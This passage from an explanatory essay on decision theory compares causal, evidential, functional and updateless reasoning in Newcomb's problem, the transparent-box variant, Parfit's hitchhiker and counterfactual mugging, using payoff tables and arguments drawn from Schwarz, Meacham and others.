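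Even these programs can fail to settle. Bell and colleagues construct a game with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to mix them equally, but a program close to that policy learns to move away from it. They suspect the same happens in rock, paper, scissors when a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −10, and the opponent copies the program's probabilities. In their simulations, programs that mostly took the highest-rated action kept changing which action they rated highest, and the cycles grew longer. They haven't proved that the cycling continues forever, and their results cover only simple learners that don't model their surroundings.

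Later work covers a wider class of problems. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers environments that can run a copy of the program to find out what it would have done after a completely different history, such as one in which every reward had been zero. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a similar failure when several programs learn at once. Each tries to learn the best response to the others while they are still changing, so its estimates average over policies the others no longer follow, and the programs may end up cycling through policies.

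Bell and colleagues suggested that a program could in principle avoid these traps by learning the value of whole policies instead of single actions, though they didn't know how practical this would be. Both kinds of learner still depend on decision theory, because their designers have given them something like a supposition rule. A program that compares actions under its current policy holds the forecast fixed, while one that compares policies lets the forecast vary.

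## Plans made before the prediction and choices made after it

A player who hears about Newcomb's problem before the predictor makes its forecast can still influence that forecast, so even a CDT agent has a reason to favour one box. Suppose she can *bind* herself, ensuring that she will take only the opaque box whatever she prefers later. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she can expect $990,000 by binding herself but only $11,000 by staying free, because she would then take both boxes. She should therefore pay up to $979,000 to bind herself. But once the predictor has made its forecast, she would pay up to $1,000 to be free again.

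### An ordinary problem of timing

Economists call a foreseeable reversal like this *time inconsistency*. A central bank, for example, may promise to keep inflation low. Once firms and workers have set prices and wages on that basis, the bank can boost employment for a while by letting inflation rise. People foresee this, so they don't believe the promise unless something stops the bank from breaking it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed such problems in 1977.

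On one view, Newcomb's problem is just another example of the difference between planning before a prediction and choosing after it, and needs no new decision theory. The player should bind herself to taking one box if she can do so before the prediction, but take both if the prediction has already been made and she is not bound. On this view, people disagree only because they confuse the question of what to bind oneself to beforehand with the question of what to choose afterwards.

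It is useful to ask separately what to plan before the prediction and what to choose after it, but the answers "one box" to the first question and "both boxes" to the second come from CDT. An EDT agent prefers one box at both times, so anyone who gives different answers has already adopted a supposition rule. For a player who cannot bind herself, the view amounts to the causal advice to take both boxes, which one-boxers dispute.

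Binding does not make one-boxing a rational decision either. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts that a rational agent would bind herself if she knew about the game early enough. But binding would turn her later self into an automaton, who would take one box because she was carrying out a plan, without deciding anything.

Most players would hear about the game too late, so Wolfgang Spohn has suggested that people bind themselves now, in case they ever face it. Schwarz objects that this could backfire. In a game called Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts the million in the opaque box only for people who would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, but their earlier commitments determine what they find. If the predictions are always right, the winnings are:

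| Commitment for Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If a player will face either Newcomb's problem or the Revenge, committing to one box is better on average only if the chance of Newcomb's problem is above about 50.03 per cent. A commenter on Schwarz's article replies that life resembles Newcomb's problem much more than the Revenge, because people often offer opportunities to those they judge trustworthy. That seems right, but Schwarz answers that people in such situations also care about integrity and about each other, so their choices may not have the payoffs of Newcomb's problem.

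### Whether a rational plan must be rational to carry out

A theory that recommended a plan and then forbade its steps would be odd. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, considers a principle that rules this out: "If a plan is rationally choosable then it is rationally implementable." A plan is choosable if it would be a rational choice for someone whose options were complete plans, and implementable if she could rationally choose each step when she came to it. Schwarz applies the principle only to agents whose basic desires stay the same and who learn nothing relevant about the world between the steps.

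When a CDT agent plans to take one box and later takes both, the predictor makes its forecast in between, so her situation has arguably changed. In a harder test, which Schwarz adapts from Ahmed, the forecast comes before she makes any plan. The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if an infallible predictor foresaw that she would take only that box. She can take one box, take both, or toss a fair coin to decide. The predictor can foresee that she will toss the coin but not how it will land.

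Before she sees what is in the opaque box, she also has to bet on whether the forecast matches the number of boxes she took. Betting on a match wins $25 or loses $75. Betting on a mismatch wins $75 or loses $25. Her total winnings, averaged over the coin toss where there is one, are:

| Plan | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on a match | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on a mismatch | $75 | $75 |
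| Both boxes, bet on a match | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet on a mismatch | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet on a match | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet on a mismatch | $125 | $25 |

Suppose she can settle both stages at once. If she were sure of taking one box, she would expect the opaque box to be full, and taking both boxes and betting on a mismatch would look better. If she were sure of taking both, taking one box and betting on a mismatch would look better. Tossing the coin is the only stable plan, and therefore the only one that CDT permits. If she is sure of tossing it, she thinks the two forecasts are equally likely, and no other plan beats the coin toss's average of $75.

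Suppose instead that she makes the choices one at a time. She knows that if she deliberately takes one box, she will later bet on a match, because the predictor is infallible. If she is sure of taking one box, she expects $125 from doing so and only $25 from taking both, so taking one box is stable. Taking both boxes is also stable but is worth only $25, and Schwarz favours a version of CDT in which the agent picks the best of the stable options. So she takes one box, bets on a match and leaves with $125. Her choices differ from the only plan she could rationally have chosen in advance, and she does better than if she had been able to plan.

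Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, explains the mismatch by what the agent controls. When she makes the first choice she can't yet make the second, so she should treat her later self much like another person. Her earlier and later selves can each choose well and still do worse than they could have done together, as two prisoners can in the prisoner's dilemma. The agent has different options in the two versions, which is a good reason to deny that she contradicts herself. A more permissive CDT, which allows any stable option, also lets her carry out the plan with the coin. EDT has no mismatch here, because by its standard taking one box and betting on a match is the best plan, and each step is still best when she reaches it.

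The best plan can also begin with a step that is not the best first step. In Schwarz's *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)*, an agent can go through a left-hand door to collect $7, or through a right-hand door to choose between a black box and a white one. A psychologist who knows which box she would pick has put $10 in it and nothing in the other. The agent has no idea which she would pick. The plan "go right and take the black box" is worth $5 to her, and so is the plan with the white box, so going left is the best plan. But going right is the better first step, because she would then pick the box with the $10. Schwarz notes that the puzzle disappears if a plan may leave the choice of box open.

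### Four ways to treat an earlier plan

Suppose a CDT agent learns about Newcomb's problem before the prediction, and somebody offers to bind her to taking one box for $10,000. If she refuses, she can still take one box or both after the prediction. What she does depends on how she relates her present plans to her later choices.

- A *naive* agent adopts whichever plan looks best now, without asking whether she will keep to it. She refuses the offer and plans to take one box. After the forecast she thinks again and takes both.
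- A *sophisticated* agent predicts her own later choices and plans around them. She foresees that she would take both boxes, so she pays for the binding.
- A *resolute* agent refuses the offer, resolves to take one box, and does so because she resolved to.
- An *updateless* agent also refuses the offer and takes one box, but not because of any resolution. After the forecast she works out which plan would have looked best before it, and follows that plan.

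The last two agents differ if they first hear about the game after the forecast. The resolute agent then has no earlier plan to keep, so she takes both boxes. The updateless agent still takes one. If the predictor is 99% accurate about each of them, their average winnings are:

| Agent | Hears before the forecast | Hears after the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Sophisticated | $980,000 | $11,000 |
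| Resolute | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Updateless | $990,000 | $990,000 |

The naive method is simple and works well as long as the agent's preferences don't reverse. When they do, she relies on a plan she could easily have predicted she would drop.

The sophisticated agent avoids that mistake, but foresight doesn't help her if she can't bind herself. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) discusses a case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece gives her utility equal to its share of the apple, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Taking one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite number, so each piece is worth taking whatever she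 does about the rest. Eve takes them all and ends up with −9, even though she foresaw this. She could have had nearly 1 by binding herself to stop after a hundred pieces.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself, not the theory she follows. Meacham rejects this excuse because it amounts to saying that she would have done well in a different situation. A resolute or updateless Eve would stop in time even without the ability to bind herself, which weakens the excuse.

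A resolute agent gets the advantages of binding without having to bind herself. In *The philosopher's paradox*, Hoefer and Viger (2019) offer some support for resoluteness by comparing a decision to a golf swing. A good swing includes a follow-through after the ball has gone, and they argue that a rational decision likewise has to fit with the person's other intentions over time. The comparison explains why a player who secretly meant to switch would probably find the box empty. It explains less clearly why a player who wants only money should follow through once the box is full. A golfer who had no inclination to stop her swing before the ball left, but could stop it afterwards, would lose nothing by stopping.

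Updateless choice requires neither willpower nor an actual earlier plan. Meacham's rule, for example, is to follow the plan that looked best by one's initial credences. An agent who follows it can still use what she learns, because a plan may include different acts for different observations. But Meacham acknowledges that the rule can be bad advice for someone who won't follow it later. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. The best plan is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go, whereas a sophisticated agent would stay at home.

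### When the player can see the million

In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, the player can see what is in both boxes before she chooses. One box contains $1,000. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other only if it predicted that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. If the predictor is perfect and she sees the million, she can infer that she will take only that box. Yet she can also see the $1,000, and taking both boxes would apparently pay $1,001,000.

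As in the ordinary game, the difficulty arises only when she considers taking both boxes, because a perfect predictor never fills the box for a player who takes both. A CDT agent treats the contents of the full box as fixed and would take both. An EDT agent would too, as long as she allows some chance that the predictor is wrong, because she can already see what is in the box and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. A good predictor foresees this, so neither agent is likely to see the million.

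An FDT agent takes one box. Suppose that the predictor is 99% accurate and that she would take both boxes if she saw no million. Yudkowsky and Soares have her compare these two outputs of her procedure for the case in which the box is full:

EU(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

EU(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She can see the million while she makes this calculation, but the calculation includes histories in which the million isn't there. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this partly by pointing out that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, because an EDT agent who couldn't see the million would take one box and probably get rich. They find it alarming that a rational agent could expect to lose by learning something true.

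Meacham describes a case from Arntzenius in which the loss doesn't depend on anyone filling boxes. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. An EDT agent would rather win $2 than $1 if she is told she will win, and would rather lose $1 than $2 if she is told she will lose. Both preferences favour the Red Sox, so she always bets on them and can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7.

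### Making bad outcomes impossible

Nate Soares defends one-boxing in front of a full box in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work on FDT. A deterministic program considers several acts but can perform only one. Soares concludes that programs decide by making the worse outcomes inconsistent with the facts about how the programs work.

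For example, a cook with perfect foresight might serve a guest only dishes that she will eat. If the guest would refuse liver, the cook never serves it, so the guest avoids liver without ever having to refuse it. In the transparent-box game, the player instead wants to keep it possible that she will see the million. She will never see it if she would respond by taking both boxes.

Soares applies the same reasoning to the termite letter. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of termites. If the homeowner would pay, the letter comes only when there are no termites, and her average loss is 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900. If she would refuse, it comes only when there are termites, and her average loss is $100,000. Her willingness to pay therefore affects when she gets the letter, but not whether she has termites. She should refuse even after receiving the letter, and Soares accepts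 that she then reasons as though she had not learned that it came.

Soares's correspondent accepts that this is the best policy in advance, but thinks that someone who cares about her own future should still do whatever is best given what she now knows. Soares concedes that no argument would change a committed CDT agent's mind about a problem that has already begun. This seems to describe the disagreement accurately, because making an outcome impossible is useful to someone deciding how to act across all the situations she might face, while the causal theorist is asking what to do in this one.

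In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong applies his method of forgetting to this game. He suggests that the player erase the fact that the box is full before she reasons, which leaves two consistent histories. In one she sees the million and takes one box, and in the other she sees an empty box and takes both. The first pays $1,000,000 and the second $1,000, so taking one box is better.

Leong later came to think that erasing the observation was a poor description. In *Transparent Newcomb’s Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, he replaces "she sees a full box" with "she sees a full box, or the predictor simulates her seeing one". A two-boxer can't face a full box in this game, but the predictor can still work out how she would respond to one. Leong admits that only convention makes this count as the same problem. Gallow (2021) argues, relatedly, that an agent should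 not always take her foreknowledge for granted when she deliberates. But a causal theorist can set aside the knowledge that the agent will take one box without setting aside the sight of the million.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, considers FDT's advice here "insane" and makes the same complaint about blackmail. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and is certain that nothing like this will happen to her again. An FDT agent refuses, because a good predictor probably wouldn't have blackmailed someone who would refuse. Schwarz replies that she *is* being blackmailed and can no longer avoid the blackmail. FDT favours refusing because of histories in which nobody blackmails her, and in those histories she never refuses anything. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

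Another of Schwarz's cases doesn't depend on that verdict. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He believes his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not have been born. As an FDT agent, he therefore has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in his position has no children. FDT can thus lead an agent to give something up to secure a benefit she already has.

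### An agent who defies predictions

If a player can see a forecast of her own choice, she might do the opposite. Askell, in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, imagines a machine that predicts people's acts with 99% accuracy, and a rebellious man called Bob. If Bob sees a prediction that he is at least 50% likely to do something, he doesn't do it, and if the predicted chance is lower, he does. The machine can predict Bob accurately while he can't see its predictions, but it can't show him an accurate prediction of what he will do next.

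Askell argues that three assumptions can't all be true together. They are that some process always predicts accurately, that some process always defies the prediction it receives, and that somebody can combine the two. People give up different assumptions in similar puzzles. Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop, which rules out a perfect predictor. When a time traveller sets out to kill his own grandfather, people usually conclude that he would fail, which rules out defying the prediction. Askell finds it implausible that Bob couldn't defy a prediction that somebody else showed him. The more natural conclusion is that even complete information about Bob doesn't always allow an accurate prediction. This is not very surprising, since showing him the prediction changes what he does.

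The transparent-box game still works with a player like Bob because the predictor forecasts only what she would do if she saw the million. Suppose she would take both boxes if she saw it, and only the empty box if she didn't. The predictor foresees that she would take both, so it leaves the million out. She then takes only the empty box and gets nothing, but the forecast was still correct.

In a version from Gibbard and Harper, the predictor instead forecasts how many boxes she will actually take. No forecast about the same player could then be right, so Meacham excludes such players from the game. For a player who would take one box on seeing the million and both on seeing none, either forecast would be right. If the predictor is stingy, as Meacham assumes, it leaves the box empty and she gets $1,000. To be sure of the million in this version, a player has to be someone who would leave the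 $1,000 even if she saw that the other box was empty.

### Paying when there is nothing left to gain

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker faces a similar choice in a more natural setting. She is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. If death is as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000, her prospects are:

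EU(would pay) = 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

EU(would not pay) = 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

A hitchhiker who would pay does $979,010 better on average than one who wouldn't, the same advantage that one-boxing has in the transparent-box calculation. Once she is in the city, though, paying gains her nothing and costs her $1,000. FDT and updateless agents pay anyway. CDT and EDT agents keep the money, and the driver usually predicts this and leaves them in the desert.

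Yudkowsky and Soares observe that many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. They suspect that the descriptions mislead people, since the two problems have the same structure. But the hitchhiker also has a moral reason to pay someone who saved her life. If she values keeping her word at more than $1,000, she should pay according to both CDT and EDT. Schwarz would rather change an agent's values than its decision theory, and would design a successful agent to care about other people. The case tests updateless choice on its own only if the hitchhiker cares about nothing but her money and her life.

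In Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging*, an agent is asked to pay for something she knows she will never get. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks her for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. She first hears of this after the coin has landed tails.

Before the toss, a plan to pay would have been worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a plan to refuse, $0. Now paying loses $100 and gains nothing. There is no closed box whose contents the agent's choice could be evidence about, so EDT and CDT agents both refuse. A resolute agent refuses too, because she never made a plan. An updateless agent pays, because she still gives the heads outcome the weight it had before the toss.

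The coin doesn't have to be fair. Beforehand, the plan to pay has a positive expected value whenever the probability of heads is above 1/101, or just under 1 per cent. If the probability is 2 per cent, the plan's expected value is $102, and an updateless agent hands over $100 after seeing tails, which was 98 per cent likely.

Someone could object that she should act on what she believes now, not on what she believed at the start. Meacham replies that this begs the question if it assumes the usual account of what is reasonable, since that account is what is in dispute. But the reply doesn't settle which initial credences to use. Meacham suggests the agent's own first credences, those a person with no evidence ought to have, or those of an ideal person in her position. These could assign different probabilities to heads. Two updateless agents who now agree about everything, including that the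 coin landed tails, could therefore choose differently if one began with a credence in heads above 1/101 and the other began below it.
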